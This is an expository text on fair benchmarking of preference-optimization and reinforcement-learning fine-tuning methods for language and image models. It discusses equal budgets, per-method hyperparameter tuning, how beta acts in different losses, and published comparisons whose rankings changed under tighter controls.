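In many papers, researchers treat an unequal budget as evidence for their method because the baseline had a larger budget and still lost. Anil and colleagues make this argument for their method, GRAFT, over DDPO. GRAFT generates several images per prompt with the original model, keeps those with the highest rewards and trains on them with ordinary supervised learning. A variant, P-GRAFT, trains only the early denoising steps and uses the original model for the rest.

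In the smallest of their GRAFT configurations for GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts, the original model generated four images per prompt and GRAFT kept the best one. The settings were:

| | GRAFT or P-GRAFT, best of 4 | DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories generated ($N$) | 6,400 | 16,000 |
| Share used ($f$) | 1/4 | 1 |
| Different images trained on | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Passes ($E$) | 10 | 1 |
| Batch size ($B$) | 8 | 8 |
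| Weight updates ($U$) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Gradient calls | 2,000 | 100,000 |

Anil and colleagues correctly point out that DDPO trained on ten times as many samples as GRAFT and used 50 times as many gradient calls. But GRAFT went through its images ten times, so each method processed 16,000 images, counting repeats, and made 2,000 updates. DDPO's extra gradient calls come from training on all 50 denoising steps of each image, while GRAFT picks one noise level at random. DDPO generated 2.5 times as many images as GRAFT.

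In this configuration, GRAFT scored 69.41 on an automatic measure of how well images match their prompts, the better P-GRAFT run scored 70.32, and DDPO scored 65.70. The untrained model scored between 66 and 67, depending on the evaluation.

The paper's main results table uses a different GRAFT configuration for these prompts, which keeps the best 10 of 100 images. GRAFT and P-GRAFT scored up to 71.94 in that table, but they generated 160,000 images and made 20,000 updates, ten times as many of each as DDPO. These higher scores and the claim about DDPO's larger budget come from different experiments. On a second set of 5,600 prompts, GRAFT and DDPO generated similar numbers of images (22,400 and 25,600), but GRAFT made 7,000 updates and DDPO made 3,200.

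Giving the baseline a larger budget strengthens the claim that a new method is better only if the baseline could benefit from the extra budget. Suppose a baseline scores 70 after 10,000 images and 72 after 20,000. If a new method scores 74 after 10,000, the result is stronger than a comparison at equal budgets, because the baseline improved with twice the data and still scored lower.

DDPO's result here is a different case because training left the generator worse than it started, so more of the same training was no advantage. The result shows that this DDPO run failed, but not how a working one would compare.

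Anil and colleagues did try to improve the DDPO baseline. They started with the settings from the original DDPO work, then tried lower learning rates, wider clip ranges, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a separate running average of the reward for each prompt. The penalty and the running averages stopped the collapse, but the improvement stayed small. These attempts make careless tuning a less likely explanation. They also note that the original experiments used at most 400 prompts, and that earlier researchers had already found DDPO unstable on large prompt sets.

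However, they don't test several images per prompt, which is an important setting. Each round used 32 prompts with one image each, so plain DDPO compares an image for an easy prompt with an image for a hard one, and much of the difference in reward reflects the prompts. The running averages address this, but each prompt came up only about ten times in the whole run, so they had little data. Groups of eight images per prompt, with the same total of 16,000 images, would have been a natural test. Group size mattered so much in the language-model experiments that DDPO's division of its budget may have hurt it more than the larger budget helped.

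A low score can have causes other than bad tuning. In the DexOPD comparison, DiffusionART, a reinforcement-learning baseline, finished with a GenEval reward of 0.4427, below the untrained model's 0.6446, but its OCR reward rose from 0.5486 to 0.9033. It clearly learned OCR while getting worse at GenEval, and competition between the tasks explains that more naturally than an implementation error.

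The most direct way to tell whether a baseline does poorly because of the method or because of how it was run is to test it where it is known to work. DDPO can be tested on a few hundred prompts with one of the rewards from its original publication. If it reproduces the published gains there but not with 1,600 prompts, the failure is a real finding about how DDPO scales. If it doesn't reproduce them in either case, the problem is in the code or the settings, and a larger budget won't make up for it.

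## Which hyperparameters to hold fixed and which to tune

Even with equal budgets, the experimenter has to choose a starting model, a learning rate, a value of β and perhaps a dozen other settings, or hyperparameters, for every method. Some of these must be the same for all methods, but others must differ because the same number can have a different effect in each method.

### Three groups of settings

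| Treatment | Settings |
|---|---|
| Same for every method | Starting model, prompts, preference data or reward model, trainable parameters, numerical precision |
| Determined by the budget | Trajectories or stored pairs, batch size, passes, weight updates |
| Tuned for each method | Learning rate, β, clip range, margins |

The settings in the first row define the task, and changing them can matter more than changing the method. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared eleven offline methods on four starting models. One of their tests was AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as the judge and corrects the win rate for length. DPO's win rate was 18.2 percent starting from a base version of Llama 3 8B with some supervised fine-tuning, and 40.3 percent starting from the official instruction-tuned version. Changing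 the starting model alone made a difference of 22 points, while the best of the eleven methods beat DPO by 9 points on the instruction-tuned version.

A fair comparison holds the number of trainable parameters fixed. Many laboratories save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each large weight matrix. The rank is the width of these thin matrices. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 16 gives 131,072 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. If one method trains with a rank of 16 and another with a rank of 128, the second can change the model in more ways, regardless of its loss function.

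Numerical precision can affect the comparison because fine-tuning uses very small updates. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. If a program stores its weights only in this format, an update of 0.000001 leaves a weight of 0.02 unchanged. Programs avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights. If only one method's code does so, the other method will seem to learn slowly.

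Once the experimenter has decided what to equalise, the equation linking trajectories, passes, batch size and updates determines the budget settings, so they can no longer be tuned.

The remaining settings have meaning only within one method. For example, a clip range of 0.2 is loose for the probability ratio of a single token but tight for the ratio of a whole answer. If 20 tokens each become 1 percent more likely, the whole-answer ratio rises to about 1.22, which is already outside the range.

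### The same β in three losses

β is the setting that papers most often copy from one method to another, partly because so many formulas contain the letter. *SynPO* (2025), a paper on video captioning, lists what it does in three of them. In DPO, β controls how far the model may move from the reference. In IPO (identity preference optimization), it adjusts the reward margin, and in SimPO (simple preference optimization), it scales the log-probabilities.

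The formulas show the difference. As before, $d$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. SimPO has no reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, so let $s$ be the preferred answer's average minus the rejected answer's. The losses for one pair are

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta d) \qquad L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta s - \gamma) \qquad L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(d - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

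where $\gamma$ is SimPO's margin, the lead that the preferred answer should have. Some papers write IPO's coefficient as τ. DPO's loss always falls as $d$ grows, although more and more slowly. IPO's loss is lowest when $d$ equals exactly $1/(2\beta)$, so β sets a target there.

In the earlier DPO example, $d$ is 3 and the model gives the two answers log-probabilities of −40 and −45. If both answers are 50 tokens long, their per-token averages are −0.8 and −0.9, and $s$ is 0.1. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer (minus the derivative of the loss), with $\gamma$ set to half of β.

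| Loss | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.043 | 0.091 |
| SimPO | 0.0010 | 0.0055 |
| IPO | 4.0 | −4.0 |

For this pair at β = 0.1, IPO's gradient is about 94 times as large as DPO's, and SimPO's is about 1/42 the size of DPO's. At β = 0.5, IPO's gradient reverses direction because its target for $d$ has dropped from 5 to 1, and this pair's $d$ is already above 1.

Adam cancels much of a constant difference in gradient size, so IPO wouldn't move the weights 94 times as far. But it can't cancel the change of direction or the way each pair's gradient shrinks as training separates the two responses. At β = 0.1, SimPO's gradient would shrink by only about 4 percent even if $s$ rose tenfold, from 0.1 to 1. This is why Liao and colleagues tried β values from 2 to 8 for SimPO, but from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO.

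Within a single method, β also affects how much the model learns from each pair, as Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out for SimPO in *ξ-DPO*. Ignoring the margin, a pair that the model ranks wrongly, with $s$ = −0.5, gets 12 times the weight of one that it ranks correctly, with $s$ = 0.5, at β = 5, and 148 times the weight at β = 10. Because β appears inside σ, changing it shifts the balance between the gradients of different pairs. It therefore can't, in general, only rescale the gradient and leave the point where training settles unchanged, as Liao and colleagues argue.

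The best β depends on the data. Fan and colleagues reproduce win rates from earlier work on β-DPO, a method that adjusts β during training. As β rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the win rate fell from 43 to 33 percent on pairs with a small quality gap, but rose from 7 to 31 percent on pairs with a large gap. Fixing β at 0.1 for both datasets would therefore be a poor choice for the large-gap pairs.

### Copying the baseline's settings

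Many papers on new methods take every shared setting from the method they extend. ArenaPO, an offline method for image generators, takes its shared settings from Diffusion-DPO. Preference datasets often record which generator made each image, so Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Arena as Offline Reward*, treat the human choices as a tournament between generators. They rate each generator and estimate how much better the winning image in each pair probably is. In their examples, this estimate ranges from 0.32, when a weaker generator beat a stronger one, to 4.80. ArenaPO multiplies it by a coefficient γ and inserts it into the Diffusion-DPO loss as a margin, so the model has to separate the two images by more when the estimate is larger.

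They state that they kept all of Diffusion-DPO's hyperparameters for a fair comparison: 2,000 updates, a batch size of 2,048, and a learning rate of $10^{-8}$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Diffusion-DPO has no γ, so they chose its value by grid search.

Using the baseline's hyperparameters for a new method usually favours the baseline. ArenaPO, for example, used settings that were chosen for Diffusion-DPO and not adjusted for ArenaPO. A win under these conditions is therefore stronger evidence than a win under settings chosen for the new method. Giving the baseline settings chosen for the new method tends to favour the new method. For instance, Hong and colleagues chose a learning rate from MaPO runs, which may have put Diffusion-DPO at a disadvantage.

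Copying the baseline's hyperparameters is most defensible when the new method adds one component and setting its coefficient to zero restores the baseline, as γ = 0 does here. Even then, the new component may improve the score by correcting a weakness in the copied settings. A margin keeps the gradient on a pair larger after plain DPO's gradient has shrunk, which is somewhat like more training. If Diffusion-DPO was undertrained at these settings, almost any margin would help.

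The paper's ablation supports this explanation. Li and colleagues replaced their estimated quality gaps with one fixed margin for all pairs and tried five values. On the HPS v2 prompts, a fixed margin of 2 produced between 75 and 94 percent of ArenaPO's improvement over Diffusion-DPO, depending on which of five automatic scores is used. On ImageReward, Diffusion-DPO scored 0.171, the fixed margin 0.638 and ArenaPO 0.688. They describe the fixed margin's improvement as limited, but most of the gain seems to come from having a margin at all, and the rest from the estimated quality gaps. Running Diffusion-DPO with a few higher learning rates and other values of β would show whether it can match these gains without a margin.

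It also helps to print the copied values, because "the same as Diffusion-DPO" doesn't specify them exactly. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* also followed Diffusion-DPO's published recipe on the same image generator, but used 1,000 updates, so the two versions can't both match a single original recipe.

Tool-using language models provide a stronger case for copying hyperparameters. *TIER* (Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared reward functions for training a model to solve tasks through a series of function calls. Its own reward gives partial credit for correct formatting, valid function names and arguments, and calls that run successfully, as well as credit for the right answer. A simpler reward checks only the format and the answer. All the reinforcement-learning runs shared the model, optimizer, rollout budget and hyperparameters. The detailed reward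 led to 98.6 percent accuracy, and the simple one to 66.2 percent.

Here the research question is about one replaceable part, the reward. The GRPO-style training rescales rewards within each group, so a reward with larger numbers doesn't need a smaller learning rate. One shared setting may still have favoured the detailed reward. If a model solves a task once in 100 attempts, only 8 percent of groups of eight contain at least one success, compared with 47 percent of groups of 64. The simple reward depends more on such successes, so larger groups might help it more. They would have to help a great deal, though, because the simple reward left the model at 1 percent on two-step tasks and 0 percent on tasks of four or more steps, where the detailed reward led to at least 90 percent.

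### Published settings and shared grids

Another common practice is to run each baseline with the settings its developers recommend. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) does this for DPO and SimPO, which it compares with its own method, PALRS. For DPO, it uses the original paper's β of 0.1 on small and medium datasets and NVIDIA's recommended 0.2 on the largest. For SimPO, it uses β = 2 and γ = 1.

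Using each method's published settings requires no tuning runs and leaves little room for manipulation, but it favours methods whose original experiments resemble the new one. The datasets in the PALRS comparison contain 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples, and the smallest runs use a batch of 32, so one pass over 100 pairs makes three or four updates. Settings recommended for much longer runs may not suit such short ones. Published settings also favour the new method, because its developers chose them on the task being reported.

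Li and colleagues had the same difficulty when they retrained the baselines on a newer dataset, HPD v3, with their original hyperparameters. Diffusion-DPO's ImageReward score on the HPS v2 prompts was 0.584 after training on HPD v3, compared with 0.171 after training on Pick-a-Pic v2. ArenaPO's lead shrank from 0.52 to 0.11. We can't tell from these results whether hyperparameters chosen for HPD v3 would have closed the rest of the gap.

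Searching one common grid for all methods favours those whose good values happen to lie inside it. For example, a β grid of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 covers DPO's usual range but misses SimPO's entirely.

A shared grid makes more sense for the learning rate, because all the methods change the same model with the same optimizer. For each model, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same grid for all four of its methods. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the values are $3 \times 10^{-8}$, $10^{-7}$ and $3 \times 10^{-7}$. Liao and colleagues, who also trained an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, searched between $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, so the two ranges overlap only at $3 \times 10^{-7}$. Differences in batch size and data may justify some of this gap, but at least one team could easily have missed the best learning rate for some of its methods.

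If a hyperparameter's best result comes from the lowest or highest value tried, the search should continue in that direction. When Liao and colleagues varied DPO's β on Mistral-7B-Base, only 0.01 did relatively well on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, and some other values left the model worse than before training. Since 0.01 is also the lowest value in their search range for DPO, their main comparison may have missed a better one.

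### Equal tuning budgets

If each method needs its own settings, a fair comparison depends on how those settings are searched for. In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019), Choi, Shallue and colleagues found that changing the search space could reverse the ranking of optimizers. They also noted that some optimizers contain others as special cases. Adam, for example, can approximate gradient descent with momentum if its $\epsilon$ is very large. With a thorough search, the more general optimizer should never do worse than its special cases, and it never did in their experiments.

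The same argument applies to preference-based losses. Since ArenaPO with γ = 0 is Diffusion-DPO, a search that includes γ = 0 can't do worse than Diffusion-DPO on the data used to choose γ, apart from random variation. Even a useless extra coefficient brings this advantage, because each additional value tried is another chance to get a lucky run.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues proposed a way to report the effect in *Show Your Work* (2019). They plot the best score that a researcher can expect after $k$ trials with randomly chosen settings. If $n$ trials gave the scores $v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots \le v_n$, the estimate is

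$$\text{expected best of } k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{n}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^k\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that $v_i$ is the highest of $k$ scores drawn at random from the list. Suppose five trials of method A score 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64, and five trials of method B score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. With one trial, A has the higher expected score, 62 to 60. With two trials, B leads by 64 to 62.8, and with three, by 66 to 63.2. A table of best scores would show only that B wins by 70 to 64. Dodge and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data, where logistic regression classified sentences better than a neural network until the search exceeded about ten trials.

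Recent comparisons of preference-based methods often use far more trials for some methods than for others. The table shows the hyperparameter search that Liao and colleagues ran for seven of the methods they compared, with the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. RMiPO is their own method.

| Method | Settings in the loss | Combinations tried | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
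| DPO | β | 3 | 40.3 |
| ε-DPO | ε, with β fixed | 3 | 46.4 |
| SLiC | two | 16 | 26.9 |
| β-DPO | two, with β fixed | 24 | 43.4 |
| SimPO | β and γ | 24 | 44.7 |
| SimPER | none | 1 | 48.5 |
| RMiPO | three, all fixed | 1 | 49.1 |

The learning rate was also tuned, within the same range for every method. The number of trials doesn't determine the ranking, since SLiC came last with 16 combinations and SimPER nearly first with one. But it could affect the comparison between DPO and SimPO. If the scores of different settings follow a normal distribution, the best of DPO's 3 is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and the best of SimPO's 24 is 1.95 above it, so two equally good methods would differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average. For this to explain SimPO's whole lead of 4.4 points, the standard deviation between settings would have to be about 4 points. Neighbouring values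 on a grid tend to score alike, so 24 combinations are equivalent to fewer than 24 independent trials.

The lists of hyperparameter values in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* are similarly uneven. If the search covered every combination, DPO had 9 trials per model, while SimPO and the new N-DPO each had 45 and N-SimPO had 48. Under the same assumption, the best of 45 trials would score about 0.7 standard deviations higher, on average, than the best of 9.

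One remedy is to give each method the same number of trials for tuning its own hyperparameters. With 24 trials, DPO could be tested at four learning rates with six values of β, and SimPO at the same learning rates with six pairs of β and γ. DPO's search would be denser because it has fewer hyperparameters. For a team that has to do the tuning itself, this comparison fairly reflects the effort each method takes. A study of which loss is better in principle should give SimPO more trials, until neither method improves much with another one.

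In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) thoroughly searched the hyperparameters of a method other than their main one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a small model's answers over an even smaller model's, mainly with DPO. To test whether the result depended on DPO, they tried SimPO with 32 combinations of four learning rates, four pairs of β and γ, and two dataset sizes. SimPO raised the average of 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 62.4, and DPO raised it to 63.4.

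After such a search, poor tuning is a less likely reason for SimPO's lower score. However, dataset size is a budget setting, so DPO should have the same choice of sizes. About 70 percent of DPO's lead also comes from AlpacaEval 2, where it scored 36.1 and SimPO scored 28.4. SimPO did better on four of the other ten benchmarks, so selecting settings for coding, for example, might have favoured it.

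### When a full search costs too much

Most laboratories don't have the compute for dozens of runs of every method. Liao and colleagues measured 6.17 hours per run for SimPO on four GPUs, so 24 combinations would take 148 hours for each learning rate. Options that need less compute support weaker claims.

One option is to search on a smaller model and transfer the result. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested this for DPO with a dense grid of learning rates, β values and other settings across several sizes of one model family. The best settings changed with model size and the number of updates, and Mahadik concludes that DPO needs tuning for the particular model, dataset and evaluation. A small-scale search can therefore rule out far-off settings and suggest where to look, but the final comparison needs at least a few nearby values at full size. Searching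 at two sizes is better than searching at one because it shows which way the best value moves.

Stopping bad runs early also reduces the compute needed for tuning. Mahadik found that intermediate checkpoints, saved copies of a partly trained model, indicate which settings will do well while using little compute. If an experimenter runs 24 settings for a quarter of the training and continues only the best six, the search uses the compute of 10.5 full runs instead of 24. However, this can eliminate settings that start slowly but would finish well. Learning rates usually decline during training, and a high rate can look worse before the decline than after it. With the common cosine schedule, the rate is still at 85 percent of its peak after a quarter of the run. All methods need the same stopping rule, but keeping a few more runs is safer for a method that learns slowly.

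The hyperparameter search has to use the same kind of score as the final comparison, on separate prompts. Validation loss, the loss on pairs held back from training, is easy to compute but doesn't work well as a substitute. Mahadik found that the settings with the lowest loss matched the best settings on benchmarks only weakly. In the experiments on Mistral-7B-Base, in-domain validation looked similar for all the settings, while the MT-Bench scores varied sharply.

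Partial sweeps vary some settings and hold the rest fixed. Geng and colleagues' four pairs of β and γ are a good choice because γ stays between 0.3 and 0.5 times β, which makes each pair plausible. Changing one setting at a time uses even less compute, but it can miss good combinations. For instance, a larger β might need a lower learning rate and perform poorly at the original one. A partial sweep supports the claim that a method does no better at the nearby values tried, but it doesn't show that the method has reached its best.

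With even fewer runs, a sensitivity plot shows how the score changes as one setting moves away from its default. RMiPO, for example, gives each pair its own margin, which always lies between a minimum and a maximum. Liao and colleagues varied these two bounds:

| Bounds on the margin | Mistral-7B-Instruct (%) | Llama 3 8B Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 38.5 | 50.4 |
| 0.3 to 1.6 (default) | 38.1 | 49.1 |
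| 0.5 to 1.4 | 37.4 | 48.3 |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 36.9 | 47.5 |

SimPO's tuned results were 32.1 and 44.7 percent, below every number in the table, so RMiPO's lead over SimPO doesn't depend on which of the bounds in the table it uses. SimPER scored 37.8 and 48.5 percent, above the last two rows for both models. RMiPO's lead over SimPER is smaller than the effect of changing RMiPO's bounds, so this evidence isn't enough to call either method better.

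### Credit for needing less tuning

Developers of new methods often present easier tuning as an advantage. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that its method is competitive with SimPO and KTO even with only one hyperparameter in its loss. Fan and colleagues replace SimPO's β and γ with a single margin, ξ. Before training, the program computes how strongly the starting model already separates each pair, and the user sets ξ near the top of that distribution, at the 90th to 95th percentile for pairs with small gaps and the 97th to 99.9th for pairs with large gaps.

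Skipping the hyperparameter search saves practitioners time. By the timings above, SimPO's search takes 148 hours per learning rate, DPO's three runs take about 24 hours, and one run of RMiPO takes 6.75 hours. If Mahadik is right that DPO needs new settings for each model and dataset, a team must repeat the search for every project. A method that scores half a point lower but needs no search may well be the better choice.

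But the number of hyperparameters is a poor measure of this benefit, because one very sensitive setting can take more runs to tune than three that hardly matter. Sensitivity can also vary widely for the same hyperparameter. In Fan and colleagues' own SimPO experiment, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3 to 49 percent on small-gap data, but moved it by about 1 point on large-gap data, where β was also larger.

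RMiPO may also benefit from tuning done earlier for SimPO. Its bounds of 0.3 and 1.6 are the lowest and highest values of γ in SimPO's search range, and its β of 2 comes from that range too. This is no reason to reject RMiPO, because the same constants worked on all four starting models. The margins it produced also clustered around 0.4 for Mistral and 1.4 for Llama, close to the best fixed values from SimPO's search. So far, though, these results cover only two model families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

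The curve of expected best score against number of tuning trials shows how much tuning each method needs. A method that works well with almost any setting starts high and stays nearly flat, while one that needs careful tuning starts low and may overtake it. Readers can compare the methods at the number of trials they can run. If a method has supposedly universal defaults, it also helps to run it once with those defaults on a model and a dataset that weren't used to choose them, and to compare it with a baseline that gets a full search there.

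## Published comparisons in which the controls changed the ranking

Most readers care about a poorly chosen β or an unequal budget only if it changes which method wins. Several research groups have repeated published comparisons under more equal conditions, and some of the rankings changed. The causes were mostly the number of training stages (one or two), the β values searched and, for image generators, the way an image's probability was estimated, and seldom batch size.

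### One stage or two

Most offline methods, including DPO, start from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate good answers. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) start from the raw pre-trained model and do both jobs at once, with a loss of the form

$$L = -\log p_w + \lambda\, L_{\text{pref}}$$

$p_w$ is the geometric mean of the preferred answer's token probabilities. The first term trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, and λ sets the weight of the preference term, which uses the odds, $p/(1-p)$. For example, an answer with a mean token probability of 0.6 has odds of 1.5. Neither method needs a reference model.

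Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, suspected that the imitation term was redundant. With ASFT this is easy to see. Its preference part equals $-\log p_w - \log(1-p_l)$, where $p_l$ is the rejected answer's average probability, so the whole loss is

$$L_{\text{ASFT}} = -(1+\lambda)\log p_w - \lambda\log(1-p_l)$$

The preferred answer therefore appears twice. Its term has 11 times the weight of the rejected answer's term when λ = 0.1, and twice the weight when λ = 1. The weights approach equality only as λ grows without limit, which amounts to dropping the imitation term.

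To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public set of about 61,000 preference pairs. The one-stage runs made one or two passes with the original loss. The two-stage runs made one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then one pass with the preference loss. At a batch size of 128, a pass takes about 478 updates, so runs of either kind had at most about 955. The table shows win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2, with and without its length correction, and on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts. A language model judges the answers in both benchmarks.

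| Method | Starting model | Imitation term | AlpacaEval 2, corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Pre-trained | Yes | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| ORPO | Supervised | Yes | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| ORPO | Supervised | No | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| ASFT | Pre-trained | Yes | 14.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| ASFT | Supervised | Yes | 11.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| ASFT | Supervised | No | 16.4 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
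| DPO | Supervised | No | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

In its original form, ORPO is 8.6 points behind DPO on the length-corrected score. With a separate first stage, it is 0.7 points ahead, but each score has an uncertainty of about 0.8 points. ORPO is also still 2.2 points behind on each of the other two measures. Adding the stage closed the length-corrected gap but did not clearly reverse the order. It had a bigger effect on the ranking of ORPO and ASFT, which looked equally good in their original forms but ended up 7.7 points apart.

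Starting from the supervised model improved scores only when the imitation term was also removed from the loss. With the term still included, both methods scored lower from the supervised model than from the pre-trained one.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested λ values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and stopped there even though the highest worked best. A larger λ makes the imitation term matter less, so a one-stage run with λ = 5 or 10 might have recovered some of the difference. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of ORPO's improvement requires two stages.

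### Is it still ORPO?

ORPO is attractive because it needs only one stage, so its supporters could object that the two-stage version is a different method with the same name. This objection is sound for someone choosing a complete recipe, because a team that runs ORPO as published should expect a result like 14.8, and a table that lists only 24.1 would mislead them.

The two-stage version shows whether ORPO's preference loss is worse than DPO's. The original comparison couldn't show this because the two methods also differed in their starting model and imitation term. Gorbatovski and colleagues say they changed ORPO and ASFT to make the comparison consistent, not to propose new methods.

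The extra stage may also need little data. A separate experiment varied the amount of supervised data from UltraChat, a collection of about 208,000 conversations. With 5 to 10 percent of it, the methods reached at least 95 percent of the score they got with all of it. Teams that start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning can skip the stage. A comparison can include both versions of ORPO, as long as their names differ.

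### A β for losses that had none

Neither ORPO nor ASFT originally had a β like DPO's. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by multiplying the log odds by β inside the logistic function, so that β = 1 gives the original preference loss. (The setting that some programs already call "beta" for these methods is the weight λ.) The researchers then tried at least six values of β for each of eight methods, usually with four learning rates.

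For a 3-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4. ASFT's best β was 0.001, compared with an implicit value of 1 in the original method.

The gradient suggests why the effect is so large. If $o$ is the logarithm of an answer's odds, ASFT pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected one with strengths

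$$\text{up: } \frac{\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta o_w)\big)}{1-p_w} \qquad \text{down: } \frac{\beta\,\sigma(\beta o_l)}{1-p_l}$$

Suppose the preferred and rejected summaries both have an average token probability of 0.3. At β = 1, the upward push on the preferred summary is 1 and the downward push on the rejected one is 0.43. If training lowers the rejected summary's probability to 0.1, the downward push falls to 0.11, and ASFT mostly trains the model to imitate the preferred summaries. At β = 0.001, both pushes start at about 0.0007. Adam largely compensates for their small size, so the model learns as much from the rejected summaries as from the preferred ones.

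The control raised ASFT's win rate from about 44 to 87.2 percent, but ASFT still ranked last. The other seven methods scored between 90.2 and 92.6 percent. With 500 test summaries, a win rate near 91 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the order of those seven is weak evidence of which is better.

With the 8-billion-parameter model and general instructions, tuning β changed the ranking. It raised ORPO's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score by 3.46 points to 28.25, moving it from fourth place to first. Without that gain, ORPO would have scored about 24.8, below DPO (26.82), SimPO (27.65) and IPO (28.18). However, the lead depends on a single setting. When Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings, ORPO scored 25.67 and fell back to fourth.

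### Pairwise and pointwise losses

After these changes, the eight methods fell into two groups. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO have pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT have pointwise losses, which separately raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score.

For example, suppose a model gives the preferred answer a score of 2 and the rejected one a score of 1. With β = 1, ORPO's pairwise loss is 0.31 and ASFT's pointwise loss is 1.44. Lowering both scores by 1.5 leaves the difference unchanged, so the pairwise loss is still 0.31. The pointwise loss falls to 0.95, although the model is no better at telling the answers apart.

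| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2, 8B, best setting | AlpacaEval 2, 8B, mean of best three | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.82 | 26.16 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.18 | 27.07 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.65 | 26.99 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.25 | 25.67 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.15 | 22.52 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.21 | 22.51 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.19 | 22.75 | 31.0 |
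| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.82 | 20.26 | 30.8 |

The AlpacaEval 2 columns give length-corrected win rates for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy on six mathematics tests, which don't use a language model as judge. Every pairwise method beats every pointwise one in all three columns. Gorbatovski and colleagues found the same result with Mistral 7B on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard.

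They also ran a permutation test, which counts how many of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four produce a gap between the group averages at least as large as the actual one. With the 8B model, only the actual grouping did, so p = 1/70, or 0.014. This is the lowest value the test can give, and it occurs whenever one group takes the top four places, whether the lead is 0.1 points or 10. The result was the same on all four measures, but all four describe the same eight trained models, so they aren't independent confirmations.

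With the 3B model, the results on general instructions were mixed. Pairwise methods took the top four places on ArenaHard and on the raw AlpacaEval 2 score, leading pointwise methods by an average of 1.4 and 1.5 points. Their lead was 0.49 points on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score (p = 0.057) and 0.01 points on MT-Bench's ten-point scale (p = 0.443). The two groups also overlapped in mathematics with Qwen2.5 7B, where SimPO, a pairwise method, scored below two pointwise methods.

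Comparing two losses that share a score is a cleaner test than comparing groups. ORPO and ASFT both use odds, and with the 8B model they finished 7.4 points apart. Gorbatovski and colleagues made a similar pair from AlphaPO, which scores answers differently, by putting its score into a pairwise and a pointwise loss. In mathematics, the pairwise version led by 0.2 points with the 7B model and by 2.4 points with the 14B model. However, the best pointwise setting at 14B used the lowest values tried for both coefficients, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap.

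Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain the main 8B result, because the search favoured the pointwise methods. In the listed grids, the four pointwise methods had 112 combinations of β and learning rate, while the pairwise methods had 67. SimPO had only seven, all with one learning rate. The range of learning rates is a more serious concern, because APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest rate tried, $3\times10^{-7}$, and may have done better at a lower one.

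Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's limited capacity. A model tends to score all answers high for some prompts and low for others. Pairwise losses don't penalize this tendency, but pointwise losses do, and correcting it uses capacity that could go into ranking difficult pairs. They expect a gap only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model can do both on very easy tasks and makes little progress with either loss on very hard ones.

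A small simulation supports this explanation. It used networks with one to eight hidden units, trained to rank pairs of numbers, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The two kinds of loss did equally well unless a prompt bias was built in. With that bias, pairwise losses were clearly more accurate at three hidden units, but the gap vanished above four. Larger language models differ from smaller ones in more than capability, so the match with the 3B and 8B results is only suggestive.

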